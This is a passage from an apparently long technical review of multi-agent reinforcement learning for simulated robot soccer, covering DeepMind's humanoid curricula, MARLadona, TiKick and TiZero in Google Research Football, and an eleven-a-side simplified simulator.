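Each player learned only from its own experience, without the kind of value function that MAPPO gives information about the whole game. To provide varied teammates and opponents, Liu and colleagues used *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. They had 32 learners and drew four at random for every match. Each learner had a rating like a chess player's, which predicted its results:

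expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

From time to time, the program compared a learner with another chosen at random. If the learner's expected win rate against the other was below 47 per cent, a gap of about 21 Elo points, the program gave it a copy of the other's network and about half of the other's settings. The program then altered each setting with a probability of 10 per cent.

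These settings included the weights in the reward:

reward = w₁ × goal scored − w₂ × goal conceded + w₃ × ball's speed towards the opponents' goal + w₄ × own speed towards the ball

The ratings depended only on match results, so a learner whose reward weights made it chase the ball and lose would end up copying a better one. Nobody had to find good weights by hand. In one version, each part of the reward also had its own discount factor. With steps of 0.05 seconds, γ = 0.999 gives a horizon of about 50 seconds and γ = 0.9 gives one of only half a second. A player could therefore plan far ahead for goals without also planning far ahead for its run to the ball.

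| Part of the reward | How its settings evolved |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | Players looked further ahead |
| Conceding a goal | Players looked further ahead; the weight fell towards zero, then rose late in training |
| Ball's speed towards the goal | Players looked further ahead |
| Own speed towards the ball | The weight soon fell, and players looked only a short way ahead |

The learners thus concentrated on scoring first and on defending later.

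Liu and colleagues had no hand-written team to use as a benchmark, so they ran a million matches among ten teams from earlier training runs and selected three as test opponents. The three formed a cycle in which A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B 71.1 per cent against C, and C 65.3 per cent against A. B had the highest rating of the ten and A only the fifth highest, so predicting matches between them from ratings alone would have meant picking the wrong team.

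Giving the value function memory sped up learning, perhaps because it could then estimate the other players' skill from their behaviour. A team whose policies also had memory ranked first in a tournament among the study's own teams but did less well against the three test opponents. The team may have adapted too closely to the other learners in its population.

Match statistics provide part of the evidence that players had begun to cooperate. Early in training, teammates crowded around the ball, and later they spread out. The total number of passes hardly changed, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as common as interceptions over that distance. If a long kick were equally likely to reach any of the other three players, interceptions would be twice as common as passes. If players had only been kicking the ball further, long interceptions would also have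 increased, but their number stayed flat.

Liu and colleagues also gave players false information about one object at a time and measured how much their choice of action changed. The ball's position always mattered most. After about 5 billion training steps, the teammate's position began to matter more, and it had a larger effect than either opponent's position.

Liu and colleagues tested passing by giving one player the ball, with both opponents ahead of it and its teammate to the left or right. They counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds. After 5 billion training steps, the player usually tried to dribble past the opponents, and there were 31 passes and 190 interceptions across both teammate positions. After 80 billion steps, there were 132 passes and 51 interceptions. These counts are the most direct evidence of cooperation in the study, although they come from one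 learner in a situation designed to make passing attractive.

### Humanoids that learn in stages

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, replaced the simple body with a humanoid that has 56 joint angles to control, and let players choose new target angles every 0.03 seconds. A beginner's random commands make such a body twitch and fall over, as DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes, so it would hardly ever reach the ball. Training therefore had three stages:

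1. **Movement.** Liu and colleagues cut 105 minutes of motion-capture recordings of footballers into snippets of four to eight seconds and trained a separate policy to imitate each one. A single network, the *motor module*, then learned from all these policies. It takes 60 numbers that represent an intended movement and converts them into joint commands. Even random intentions now produce coherent movement.
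2. **Drills.** Separate populations learned to follow a moving target, dribble after one, shoot, and kick the ball to a distant target. For each drill, another network learned to imitate the best player without knowing where the target was. The result is a *drill prior*, a general habit of dribbling or shooting.
3. **Matches.** Sixteen players learned two-against-two soccer through population-based training, each with a copy of itself as its teammate.

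In the third stage, each player tried to maximise

shaped reward − λ × difference from the drills

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of action probabilities is from another, in this case a weighted mixture of the four drill priors. If the weights are equal, a player that acts exactly like one prior receives a penalty of at most log 4, or about 1.4, however little it resembles the others. It can therefore switch from running to shooting with little penalty. Population-based training adjusted λ and the weights of the drills and rewards.

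The third stage took six weeks and 80 billion steps, equal to about 76 years of play. That is about 2,700 times as many steps as Qin and colleagues used to train each of their full-match teams. A pool of 4,096 worker programs simulated the matches, while 128 servers ran the players' networks.

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with exactly one player of a team within 2 metres of the ball | Falling | Over 85% |
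| Share of touches that were passes of at least 5 metres | 0% at the start | 6% |
| Share of those passes longer than 10 metres | Lower | About 40% |
| Influence of the ball's position on a player's actions, compared with its teammate's position | 40 times as large | Less than 5 times as large |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side in a set situation | Under 50% | 60% |

Players first learned to get up, recovering from 80 per cent of falls after six hours of training. They began to shift from chasing the ball to playing as a team only after about a day. Liu and colleagues also used a measure from the analysis of human football that is high when a player waits in a spot where it can receive a pass and is likely to score. This measure rose during training, although no reward was based on it.

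The division of work between teammates is stronger evidence of teamwork than the passing. If the player always kicks forwards, sending 60 per cent of kicks towards the correct side is not far above chance. The low share of passes among touches is weaker evidence of poor passing, because a player dribbling the ball may touch it many times before passing.

Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper uses two players a side throughout, mainly to save computation, although the simulator accepts any number. *Team Players*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also refers to two-member teams. *MARLadona* (Li, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024), a study of learned soccer for larger teams, describes the humanoid work as three against three. That is probably a mistake, unless it refers to something added to the version published in *Science Robotics* in 2022.

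They also compared four versions of the third stage, training three populations of 16 players with each.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and simple shaped rewards (the standard version) | The best players, with similar results from all three populations |
| The same, with two extra rewards for teamwork | Good, but generally worse than the standard version |
| Drills, with rewards only for goals scored and conceded | Players scored but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall |
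| Simple shaped rewards without drills | Two populations rolled along the floor; the third ran but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |

Players earned the extra rewards for kicking the ball towards a teammate and for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Those trained with these rewards moved the ball towards the goal about 30 per cent more slowly. The new rewards may have conflicted with the old ones, and a population of 16 may have been too small to tune so many settings. All four versions used the motor module, so the comparison doesn't show how much the human recordings helped.

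### How far a staged curriculum is end to end

The trained humanoid's networks turn observations into joint commands without a hand-written passing routine, formation or rule for choosing a skill. This makes it much closer to end-to-end learning than any of the hybrid teams. But it did not learn everything together from match results. Its motor module stayed fixed after the first stage, and people selected the recordings, the four drills and the rewards for each drill. The simulator also supplied the positions of the ball and goals, so the players did not have to estimate them from images.

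Unlike the fixed skills in Stone and Veloso's layered learning, the drills only guide the players, who can depart from them when the improvement in match results outweighs the penalty for doing so. Records of play show that players combine the drills. A player preparing to kick acts less as it would in the drill for following a target and more as it would in those for shooting, dribbling and kicking to a target.

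The last stage can therefore reasonably be called end-to-end learning above a fixed motor module, but the system as a whole did not learn soccer from scratch. The failures without drills show how much this earlier training contributed. 2D players don't have to learn to walk, but drills in intercepting and passing could serve the same purpose without leaving hand-written code in the final team.

Later work took the staged approach to physical robots. DeepMind trained a small humanoid, the OP3, in separate skills, then combined them through one-against-one self-play in simulation and transferred the result to the real robot without further training. In 2024 Tirumala and colleagues extended this work to play from the robot's onboard vision. *Learning vision-driven reactive soccer skills for humanoid robots*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues, also uses a single learned controller to connect vision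 and movement. This work advances motor control and perception, but play without teammates involves no passing and no shared reward to divide.

Su and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, applied learned team play to four-legged robots. They used MAPPO to train attackers and defenders in turn, switching when the side in training passed a score threshold against a fixed pool of earlier opponents. Versions of the system limited to walking, or to walking and dribbling, sometimes failed to learn an effective strategy. Su and colleagues ran the full system on real robots, which played against other robots and against people.

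Physical teams can now be much larger. Robohub's *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (2026) reports a match between HTWK Robots and B-Human, whose code Labiosa and colleagues used for their hybrid team. The match shows that 22 humanoids can share a field, but it doesn't show that they can learn to play as teams.

### MARLadona: three against three on one graphics card

Li and colleagues removed the difficulty of walking to concentrate on teamwork. Their players are upright cylinders in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator that runs thousands of games at once on a graphics card. A policy chooses every run and kick by setting five numbers. Three are the player's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the other two are the speed and direction of a kick, which take effect only when the ball is close enough. A fixed controller converts the movement speeds into forces, so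 the policy doesn't have to learn how to produce a given speed.

One policy must work for teams of different sizes, and it should not matter in which order it receives information about the other players, as it did for Cyrus's pass predictor. MARLadona handles this with a *global entity encoder*:

1. For each nearby player, the encoder combines information about that player with the observer's own situation and the ball.
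2. The same small network converts each combination into 16 numbers.
3. For each of the 16 positions, the encoder keeps the largest number among the teammates, and does the same separately for the opponents.
4. The policy network receives these two lists along with the observer's own information.

Suppose two teammates produce lists of three numbers instead of 16, (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, 0.4). Taking the larger number in each position gives (0.7, 0.9, 0.4) in either order, and the combined list would still have three numbers with ten teammates. The disadvantage is that the combined list doesn't show which teammate produced which number, so very different arrangements of players can look alike to the policy.

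Training used PPO and several forms of curriculum. Small pitches and larger goals could make scoring easier at first, and the ball started nearer the learning team when that team was weak. Team size varied, up to three players a side. The learning policy also played against a pool of up to eight of its past versions, and joined the pool once it had won an average of 75 per cent of its games against the current members.

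| Reward | Weight | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or conceding a goal | +100 or −100, shared by the team | All of training |
| Ball leaving the pitch | −1, shared by the team | All of training |
| Collision with anything except the ball | −1 | All of training |
| Ball's speed towards the goal | 2, shared by the team | Until the first 75% win rate |
| Own speed towards a ball that no teammate controls | 0.5 | Until the first 75% win rate |
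| Facing the ball | 0.025 | Until the first 75% win rate |

Without the three temporary rewards, players never reached the ball. When Li and colleagues kept those rewards throughout training, the team won only 12 and drew 5 of 100 games against the standard team. The shaped rewards were thus necessary at the start of training but harmful later. DeepMind's earlier system used evolving weights to reduce the reward for running at the ball, whereas MARLadona simply switches its temporary rewards off.

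Team play appeared after about four hours of training on one consumer graphics card, and Li and colleagues tested the policy after about 21 hours. The test games were three against three, with the ball starting near one goal, near the other or in the middle. Averaged over these three starts, the learned team won about 80 per cent of games against a simple scripted team and lost 4 per cent. Against the opponent they call HELIOS, it won 66.8 per cent, drew 4.2 per cent and lost 29 per cent.

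### Which HELIOS, and in which game?

Li and colleagues describe HELIOS as the 2D league's best-performing framework and mention six world championships. The competition team won those championships, but the software Li and colleagues cite is HELIOS-base, which never beat the 2021 competition team in Zare and colleagues' tests.

The games also took place in Isaac Gym rather than on the soccer server. Li and colleagues wrote an interface that follows the server's message format so that HELIOS-base's programs could control players there. They reproduced the server's running and kicking as closely as they could to reduce HELIOS-base's disadvantage. The games still followed MARLadona's rules, so players started in random positions and each game ended after a goal or 30 seconds.

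These conditions favoured the learned team, which had trained in this simulator on games of this size. HELIOS-base's formations are for eleven players, and its planning relies on the server's physics. The learned players also received the positions of nearby players without delay and with only a little noise. Li and colleagues don't specify what view their interface gave HELIOS-base.

The result is still useful because HELIOS-base can intercept, pass and shoot, so beating it takes more than chasing the ball. The learned team did so after less than a day of training on modest hardware. But the result shows only that a learned team of three can beat competent hand-written code in a game built for the learner. It is weak evidence of how a learned team would do in a full match on the server against HELIOS-base, and weaker evidence of how it would do against HELIOS.

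### TRAPS and the rules of a real league

TRAPS, a Japanese team in RoboCup's Small Size League for wheeled robots, has adapted MARLadona for competition. The league's camera system provides positions for the whole field, and one computer may control the whole team. TRAPS nevertheless gives each robot its own observations and action, because the number of joint actions grows quickly with team size (Naito, Mitsuoka and Inagaki, 2026, *TRAPS Extended Team Description for RoboCup 2026*).

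They kept the entity encoder, the past opponents and the temporary rewards, but fixed the pitch at its official size. In their experience, changing it kept players from learning exact distances, such as how far away the goal or the edge of the penalty area was. They also cut the weight on the ball's speed towards the goal from 2 to 0.2. Since the league forbids long dribbles, they added a penalty for each robot in control of the ball:

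penalty = 0.3 × robot's speed

In three-against-three simulations against a simple scripted team, the robots often kicked from a suitable distance instead of pushing the ball into the goal. In one example, an attacker lost the ball, and a teammate behind recovered it and continued the attack. Naito and colleagues describe these behaviours from replays but give no win rate, so their evidence of teamwork is weaker than Li and colleagues'.

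The robots still broke rules, for instance by entering the defence area at high speed. A penalty discourages fouls but doesn't rule them out, and a robot may still earn more reward by fouling if the penalty is small and the foul improves its chance of a goal worth 100. Naito and colleagues plan to use methods that treat rules as fixed limits. They have not yet used the policy in full three-against-three matches with physical robots.

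### From a small game to a full match

| | DeepMind, simple bodies | DeepMind, humanoids | MARLadona | RoboCup 2D league |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players a side | 2 | 2 | Up to 3 in training | 11 |
| Pitch | 432 m² in tests | 400–1,400 m² | Size varied in training | 7,140 m² |
| Length of game | Up to 45 seconds | 45 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Ball leaves the pitch | Returns nearby | Bounces back | Returns at the edge | Throw-in, corner or goal kick |
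| Information about other players | Nearly complete | Mostly complete | Nearly exact, for the closest players | Partial and noisy |
| Opponents in tests | Other learned teams | Other learned teams | Itself, a scripted team and HELIOS-base | Engineered teams |

Team size changes both what players must do and how easily they learn it. In a pair, one player can go to the ball while the other waits for a pass. In a team of eleven, the ten players away from the ball also have to divide the field among themselves. By the rough calculation used earlier, noise from one teammate doubles the number of matches a learner needs to measure its own effect, while noise from ten teammates multiplies it by eleven.

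Li and colleagues tested their MARLadona policy at up to eleven against eleven without further training. The players still made some good passes, but with more players they often bunched together and sometimes brought the game to a standstill. They also tended to drift aimlessly when opponents had the ball far away. Each player took account of only the five nearest players on each team, which may partly explain the bunching. The policy therefore transferred imperfectly to larger teams, but this doesn't show that the method would fail if training included eleven players a side. Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues, in *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 vs 11 simulated robotic football*, likewise tested a policy at full size after training it two against two.

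The small games have a smaller *field*, but not always less space per player. The 2D pitch has about 325 square metres for each of its 22 players, compared with 108 in DeepMind's simple game and 100 to 350 in the humanoid one. Even the largest humanoid pitch has only a fifth of the 2D pitch's area, so no player is far from play for long.

Simpler rules remove parts of the game. Saving stamina and protecting a lead hardly matter, as in the reduced RoboCup games. DeepMind's and MARLadona's players also don't have to deal with offside, and the humanoids are allowed to handle the ball. A full match adds limits on sight and speech, which make it harder for teammates to act on the same plan. Learned teams that start with nearly exact information avoid the noise that hurt Cyrus's results so much against HELIOS.

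The choice of opponents is the largest source of uncertainty about how strong these teams are. DeepMind's teams played only other learned teams, so their results don't show how they compare with engineered ones. The cycle among DeepMind's three test teams is a reason not to guess how they would do, since a team that dominates its own population can still lose to an unfamiliar style. MARLadona did face an unfamiliar hand-written team, HELIOS-base, but with only three players HELIOS-base could not use the formations that organize a full team.

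## Full matches in Google Research Football

Learned teams have beaten hand-written opponents in full eleven-a-side matches in Google Research Football, a free simulator modelled on football video games. Its players choose from ready-made passes, shots and runs, and they know where everyone on the pitch is. The results therefore show what learning can achieve in full matches when players don't have to learn to kick or to cope with noisy observations.

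### The game and its interface

Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) built Google Research Football from an existing open-source game. A match lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps per second, and includes offside, fouls, cards, corners and penalties. Players differ in speed and accuracy and get tired, but both teams have the same set of players.

A player has 19 actions: moving in one of eight directions, a short, long or high pass, a shot, a sliding tackle, starting or stopping a sprint or a dribble, standing still, and continuing as before. The actions have no numeric parameters, so when a player chooses a short pass, the engine calculates its power and exact angle.

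Observations come from the game's true state. A researcher can give the learner the screen image, a set of small maps or a list of 115 numbers. The format affects results even when the content is similar. After 500 million training steps against the easiest opponent, a learner that saw several recent maps won by an average of 12.9 goals, while one that used the list won by 5.7.

| | Google Research Football | RoboCup 2D league |
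|---|---|---|
| Length of match | 3,000 steps (5 minutes) | 6,000 cycles (10 minutes) |
| Actions | 19 named actions | Continuous dashes, turns and kicks |
| Observations | True positions across nearly the whole pitch | Each player's partial, noisy view |
| Timing | The game waits for the next action | The server moves on after a tenth of a second |
| Who decides | One program may choose for every player | Eleven separate programs that exchange short messages |
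| Goalkeeper | Built-in rules, in most studies | One of the team's own programs |
| Opponents | A built-in bot, or other learned teams | Other groups' engineered teams |
| Reward | Goals, with optional checkpoints | Up to the researcher |

The game also runs faster than the soccer server. A six-core machine can simulate about 140 million steps a day, or 1,600 per second, nearly four times the best rate Qin and colleagues reached with the server on 32 cores.

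The built-in bot follows hand-written rules and has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, which changes how quickly it reacts and decides. The setting is 0.05 for the easy level, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard.

By default, the learner controls only the *active player*, and simple rules move the teammates. The active player is the one with the ball when the team is attacking, and otherwise usually the defender nearest the ball. Kurach and colleagues at first let the learner switch the active player in defence, but removed this option because policies used it to hand control back to the rules.

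In the multi-agent version, every outfield player needs its own action. In an exercise with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, Kurach and colleagues compared learners that controlled one, two or three of the attackers. After 5 million steps, the learner controlling one attacker scored most often, in 38 per cent of attempts. After 50 million, the one controlling all three scored most often, in 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 68 per cent for the learner controlling one.

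The basic reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The optional *checkpoint reward* adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten zones, each closer to the opponents' goal than the last. When the team scores, it also receives the rewards for any zones it skipped. A team that reaches four zones and then scores from a distance therefore receives 0.4 + 1 + 0.6 = 2, the same as a team that carries the ball through all ten. Each zone gives its reward only once per match, so the checkpoint rewards never add up to more than the reward for one goal. They help a beginner find the goal but give a good team little reason to do anything except score.

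### The first baselines

Kurach and colleagues trained three algorithms to control the active player. Besides PPO, they used IMPALA, which collects play from hundreds of simulators for one central learner, and Ape-X DQN, which learns a value for each action. The table gives the average goal difference after training, over five runs.

| Algorithm and training | Reward | Easy bot | Medium bot | Hard bot |
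|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million steps | Goals only | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| PPO, 50 million steps | With checkpoints | 8.71 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 500 million steps | Goals only | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| IMPALA, 500 million steps | With checkpoints | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million steps | Goals only | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million steps | With checkpoints | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

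Later systems have done better, but these results show how much training an agent needs even when it controls only one player. Five hundred million steps are about 167,000 matches. After 20 million steps, IMPALA with checkpoints was still losing to the hard bot by an average of 2.2 goals.

Another early experiment tested whether a winning team was strong in general. Team A trained against the medium bot and beat it by 4.3 goals on average. Team B then trained against A and beat it by 11.9 goals, but lost to the bot by 0.3. B had learned to exploit A, and much of that skill didn't help against the bot, which was weaker than A but played differently.

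### Practice scenarios and full matches

Many papers that report success in Google Research Football tested their methods on the Football Academy, a set of eleven exercises, rather than on full matches. Ten of these exercises last at most 400 steps (40 seconds), and most end as soon as the attackers lose the ball. A 90 per cent score in one exercise means that three attackers usually score against one defender and a goalkeeper. As in Half Field Offense, the attackers don't have to prepare for a counter-attack.

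Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, tested seven algorithms on exercises and full matches against the built-in bot. The table gives the best average win rate, in per cent, that each of four of these algorithms reached during training. MAT, the Multi-Agent Transformer, chooses all the players' actions centrally, which RoboCup would not allow.

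| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | MAT | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 91.7 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| Corner kick | 50.4 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 20.0 |
| Hard counter-attack | 71.6 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 56.3 |
| Full match, five a side | 99.1 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 0 |
| Full match, eleven a side | 52.7 | 45.4 | 59.7 | 0 |

QMIX nearly matched the other methods in the smallest Academy exercise but won no full matches, so a good Academy score is weak evidence of how a method will do in a full match. With the same 100 million training steps, the best win rate fell from 99 per cent at five a side to 60 per cent at eleven, although the engine supplied the passing in both.

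MAPPO did no better than IPPO in eleven-a-side matches, perhaps because each player's own observations already contain most of the extra information that MAPPO uses in training.

Even the wins in full matches were weak evidence of teamwork. Song and colleagues found that teammates mostly drew defenders away while one key player dribbled through a weak point in the bot's defence and shot. The players cooperated more in defence, moving up together to catch attackers offside.

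### WeKick and TiKick

In 2020 Google and Manchester City held a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and more than 1,000 teams entered. Each entry controlled only the active player, a simpler task than also choosing actions for the other nine outfield players. The winner, WeKick, first imitated recorded play and then improved through *league training*, in which a program trains against a growing population of learned opponents.

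In *TiKick*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to turn WeKick into a full team. They recorded 21,947 matches of WeKick playing itself, about 66 million steps in total. They then trained a network to copy WeKick's choices and used it to control all ten outfield players. All ten ran to the ball, because WeKick had nearly always controlled the player closest to it.

They therefore added a twentieth action, "built-in", which lets the game's own rules move the player for that step. In the training data, they gave this label to the nine outfield players whom WeKick was not controlling. But a network could now match 90 per cent of the labels by always choosing "built-in", and a plain copy tended to do so. The final method corrected this in four ways:

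- It gave the rarer actions more weight.
- It added a penalty when the network chose "built-in" for the player whom WeKick had controlled.
- It kept only the matches in which the recorded team earned a total reward of at least 3, which with goal rewards alone means winning by three goals.
- It gave more weight to actions that led to better results than expected, using weight = exp(advantage / β) within fixed limits. With β = 1, an action that turned out half a goal better than expected counts 1.65 times, and one half a goal worse counts 0.61 times.

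In 500 matches against the built-in bot, TiKick won 94.4 per cent, with an average goal difference of 3.1. The plain copy won 83.4 per cent, and the first two corrections raised this to 92.6 per cent. The further rise to 94.4 per cent is small enough to be due to chance.

By the definitions used here, TiKick is a hybrid team, because its network can hand control of a player to hand-written code at any time. Huang and colleagues call it "end-to-end", and Song and colleagues object to that label for the same reason. The built-in rules also seem to have contributed a lot, since the plain copy won most of its matches while often letting those rules control its players.

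### TiZero's curriculum and self-play

*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was the first system to learn the full game without demonstrations or the "built-in" action. One network controlled all ten outfield players, with the player's number as an input. Each player received 268 values describing itself, the ball, both teams and the match, and the network had a memory of earlier steps. Simple rules controlled the goalkeeper.

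Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two A100 graphics cards. Its difficulty rose in stages:

1. At level 1, the players and the ball start close to the opponents' goal, and the opponents are slow and tire easily. Even random play sometimes produces a goal here, so the team can learn to shoot and make simple passes.
2. When the team wins often enough, the program saves a copy of it. That copy becomes the opponent at the next level, where the opposing players are stronger and the ball starts further from goal.
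3. By level 5, the team has to plan a longer attack and beat the goalkeeper. At level 10, it has to play through the whole opposing team.
4. In the "Challenge" phase that follows, the team plays its most recently saved version 80 per cent of the time and older versions 20 per cent. The phase ends when it wins 80 per cent of its games against the most recent one.
5. In the "Generalise" phase, it plays all its past versions but meets the difficult ones more often. When it averages 80 per cent against them, the program saves a new copy and returns to step 4.

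In the Generalise phase, the chance of meeting a past version is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the team's win rate against it. Suppose the team beats its three past versions 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. The squares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, so the team plays them in 3, 26 and 71 per cent of its games. This weighting is meant to prevent the rock-paper-scissors cycles that can trap plain self-play.

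Lin and colleagues also changed MAPPO because small changes to each player's policy compound across a team. Their *joint-ratio policy optimisation* multiplies the changes for all ten players and limits the product, rather than limiting each player's change separately. With a limit of 20 per cent, if all ten players change equally, each can make an action only about 1.8 per cent more likely, because 1.018^10 ≈ 1.2. In tests on other cooperative games, the method did at least as well as MAPPO and trained faster.

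Besides the reward for goals, the team earned 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal and 0.0001 for each step in possession, and lost 0.001 when players bunched together or left the pitch. The discount factor was 0.999, which gives a horizon of about 100 seconds.

With the curriculum alone, TiZero became almost as strong as the hard bot. Self-play then made it stronger than every earlier system that Lin and colleagues tested.

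| System | Games won | Goal difference | Passes per match | Passes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 2.27 | 19.2 | 73% |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 0.71 | 7.0 | 65% |
| WeKick | 26.8% | −0.47 | 5.3 | 53% |
| Hand-written entry, 15th in the Kaggle contest | 23.1% | −0.60 | 7.3 | 64% |
| Built-in bot, hard | 15.6% | −1.06 | 11.5 | 66% |

These figures are averages over several opponents. Wins and losses nearly balance across the seven systems compared, which suggests that they played one another. TiZero also ranked first on JiDi, a public platform where programs from different groups play each other, with a 95.8 per cent win rate in October 2022. This ranking is better evidence of general strength than beating the built-in bot, because Lin and colleagues did not choose the opponents.

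TiZero's passing suggests more teamwork than the solo dribbling that Song and colleagues observed, and replays show crosses, offside traps and quick counter-attacks. But the players also received a small reward for passing, so the number of passes doesn't show that they learned to pass just by trying to win.

### Weaknesses in a winning team

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, searched for situations in which TiZero plays badly. Their program placed 20 outfield players and the ball on the pitch and let play run for 128 steps. It compared how TiZero and a reference team did from the same position, each against TiZero:

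regret = reference team's result − TiZero's result

A goal scored counts as 1 and a goal conceded as −1. If the reference team scores in three of four attempts and TiZero scores in none, with no other goals, the regret is 0.75. The program then moved the players slightly and kept any version with higher regret. It stored separate examples for 160 areas of the pitch. The reference teams were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the three built-in bots.

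From random positions, TiZero did better than the reference teams on average. But in about 90 per cent of the positions that the search selected, a weaker team did better than TiZero. In some of them, TiZero's players shot into their own goal, passed to teammates who were clearly offside, or shot from a narrow angle when a teammate was better placed. Even the easy bot regularly passed to the better-placed teammate. TiZero's players also sprinted all the time and tried to block opponents instead of tackling, so a slow dribbler could get past three of them.

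Such positions might rarely occur in a match. The program also tested each one only four times, so some of the highest scores are probably partly due to luck. The mistakes still matter because a prepared opponent could try to provoke them. RoboCup teams often tune their tactics against particular rivals, whereas TiZero trained mostly against its own past versions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

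In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) tested how much of TiZero's training they could do on one older graphics card in about a week. They rebuilt the system without its memory and trained it for 170 million steps. They also raised the opponents' strength in unequal steps, from 0.05 at level 1 to 0.95 at level 10, because equal increases had made some levels much harder than the one before.

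One version received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward is the error of a network trained to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The error is large in situations the first network has seldom seen. On average, the extra reward cut the time needed to pass a training stage by 13.3 per cent.

Both versions completed all ten levels in a little over two days but made little progress in self-play. Against the medium bot, the version without the bonus averaged 31 passes and 0.66 shots per match, and the version with it averaged 29 passes and 0.11 shots. Baghi and colleagues report better shooting accuracy for the second version, but one shot every nine matches is too few to conclude much. They were studying training speed rather than trying to build a strong team, but after a week of the curriculum and self-play, their teams kept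 the ball and rarely threatened the goal.

Song and colleagues' teams won about half their matches after only 100 million steps, probably in part because they trained directly against the bot they were tested on. Learning to beat one known opponent takes much less training than learning to play well against many.

TiZero is still a reference point for recent work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as the first method claimed to master the full game from scratch. Baghi and colleagues (2026) call both TiZero and *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023) state of the art. Fictitious Cross-Play trains a second population of teams to find weaknesses in the first. It won over 94 per cent of its matches against TiKick, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). TiZero's 85 per cent came against a mixture of opponents, so the two figures don't show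 which team is stronger.

Other recent studies address narrower problems. The method in *ASALT* (2026) transfers what a team learned at five a side to eleven a side, where it reached 80 per cent of its final reward in less than three quarters of the time the comparison method needed. The gain in speed doesn't establish how strong the final team was. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, trained one policy that changes its style of play in response to plain-language instructions, but tested it at five a side.

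Several other papers used only short exercises, and good scores on these are not progress on full matches. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two small attacks against scripted defenders, and *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three Academy exercises that rewarded only goals. In *SLICR* (2026), one attacker runs at goal for at most 200 steps.

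### Is choosing actions the hard part?

TiZero shows that a single shared network can learn competent team play for ten outfield players over a whole match. OpenAI Five had already shown that agents can learn to play long matches, but in teams of five.

TiZero's result is not trivial, even with the engine's help. TiZero learned to choose whom to pass to, when to run and which space to cover, and these decisions are central to teamwork. Working out the power of a kick is a separate skill, which the Brainstormers and others had already learned on the soccer server. On this view, Google Research Football removes only the less interesting part of the problem.

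The argument is persuasive about kicking but less so about observations. TiZero's players act separately, but each knows almost exactly where everyone is. In RoboCup, guessing what teammates can see is part of teamwork. Cyrus's matches against HELIOS showed that even an engineered team gains a lot from clean observations.

Ready-made passes also give an untrained agent more successful passes to learn from. Most passes in Google Research Football reach a teammate, even the built-in bot's, while a random kick on the soccer server almost never does. But ready-made actions are not enough by themselves, since Qin and colleagues' teams had them too and still lost to HELIOS-base by nearly 13 goals a match. Those teams had trained far less, with less complete observations and against a different kind of opponent, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

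Song and colleagues suggest limiting what players can see in Google Research Football. Researchers could train TiZero's method with narrow, noisy views while keeping the same actions, opponents and amount of practice. A large drop in performance would show that much of its teamwork depended on clean observations.

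## Twenty-two players in a simplified simulator

TiZero's players had ready-made passes and almost complete information about the field. Smit, a doctoral student at Stellenbosch University, wrote a simulator and used it to train eleven-a-side teams without either. Each player controlled its own movement and saw only what was in front of it. Within about two days on one desktop computer, the learned team could beat simple hand-written opponents in this simulator, but the same method made little progress on RoboCup's soccer server.

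Smit and colleagues' 2023 journal paper also provides the most direct test of whether the number of players in training matters. It compares two teams that learned with the same algorithm for the same number of hours, one in two-against-two games and the other in eleven-against-eleven games.

### A faster and simpler game

Smit wanted other researchers to be able to afford the method, so all training had to run on one processor and one graphics card. The soccer server was too slow for this. Even with pauses removed, it ran at about 61 steps per second with 22 players, partly because each player exchanges messages with it over a separate connection. Smit's own simulator calculates all the players' movements together and runs at 1,533 steps per second. DeepMind's simulator with simple bodies, which has more realistic physics, ran at only about 15 steps per second with 22 players.

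These speeds are for players that move at random. When neural networks chose the actions, Smit's simulator was 14 times as fast as the soccer server, down from 25 times.

| | Smit's simulator | Soccer server |
|---|---|---|
| A player's controls | Two numbers: forward or backward movement, and rotation | Dash, turn, kick and tackle, each with its own settings |
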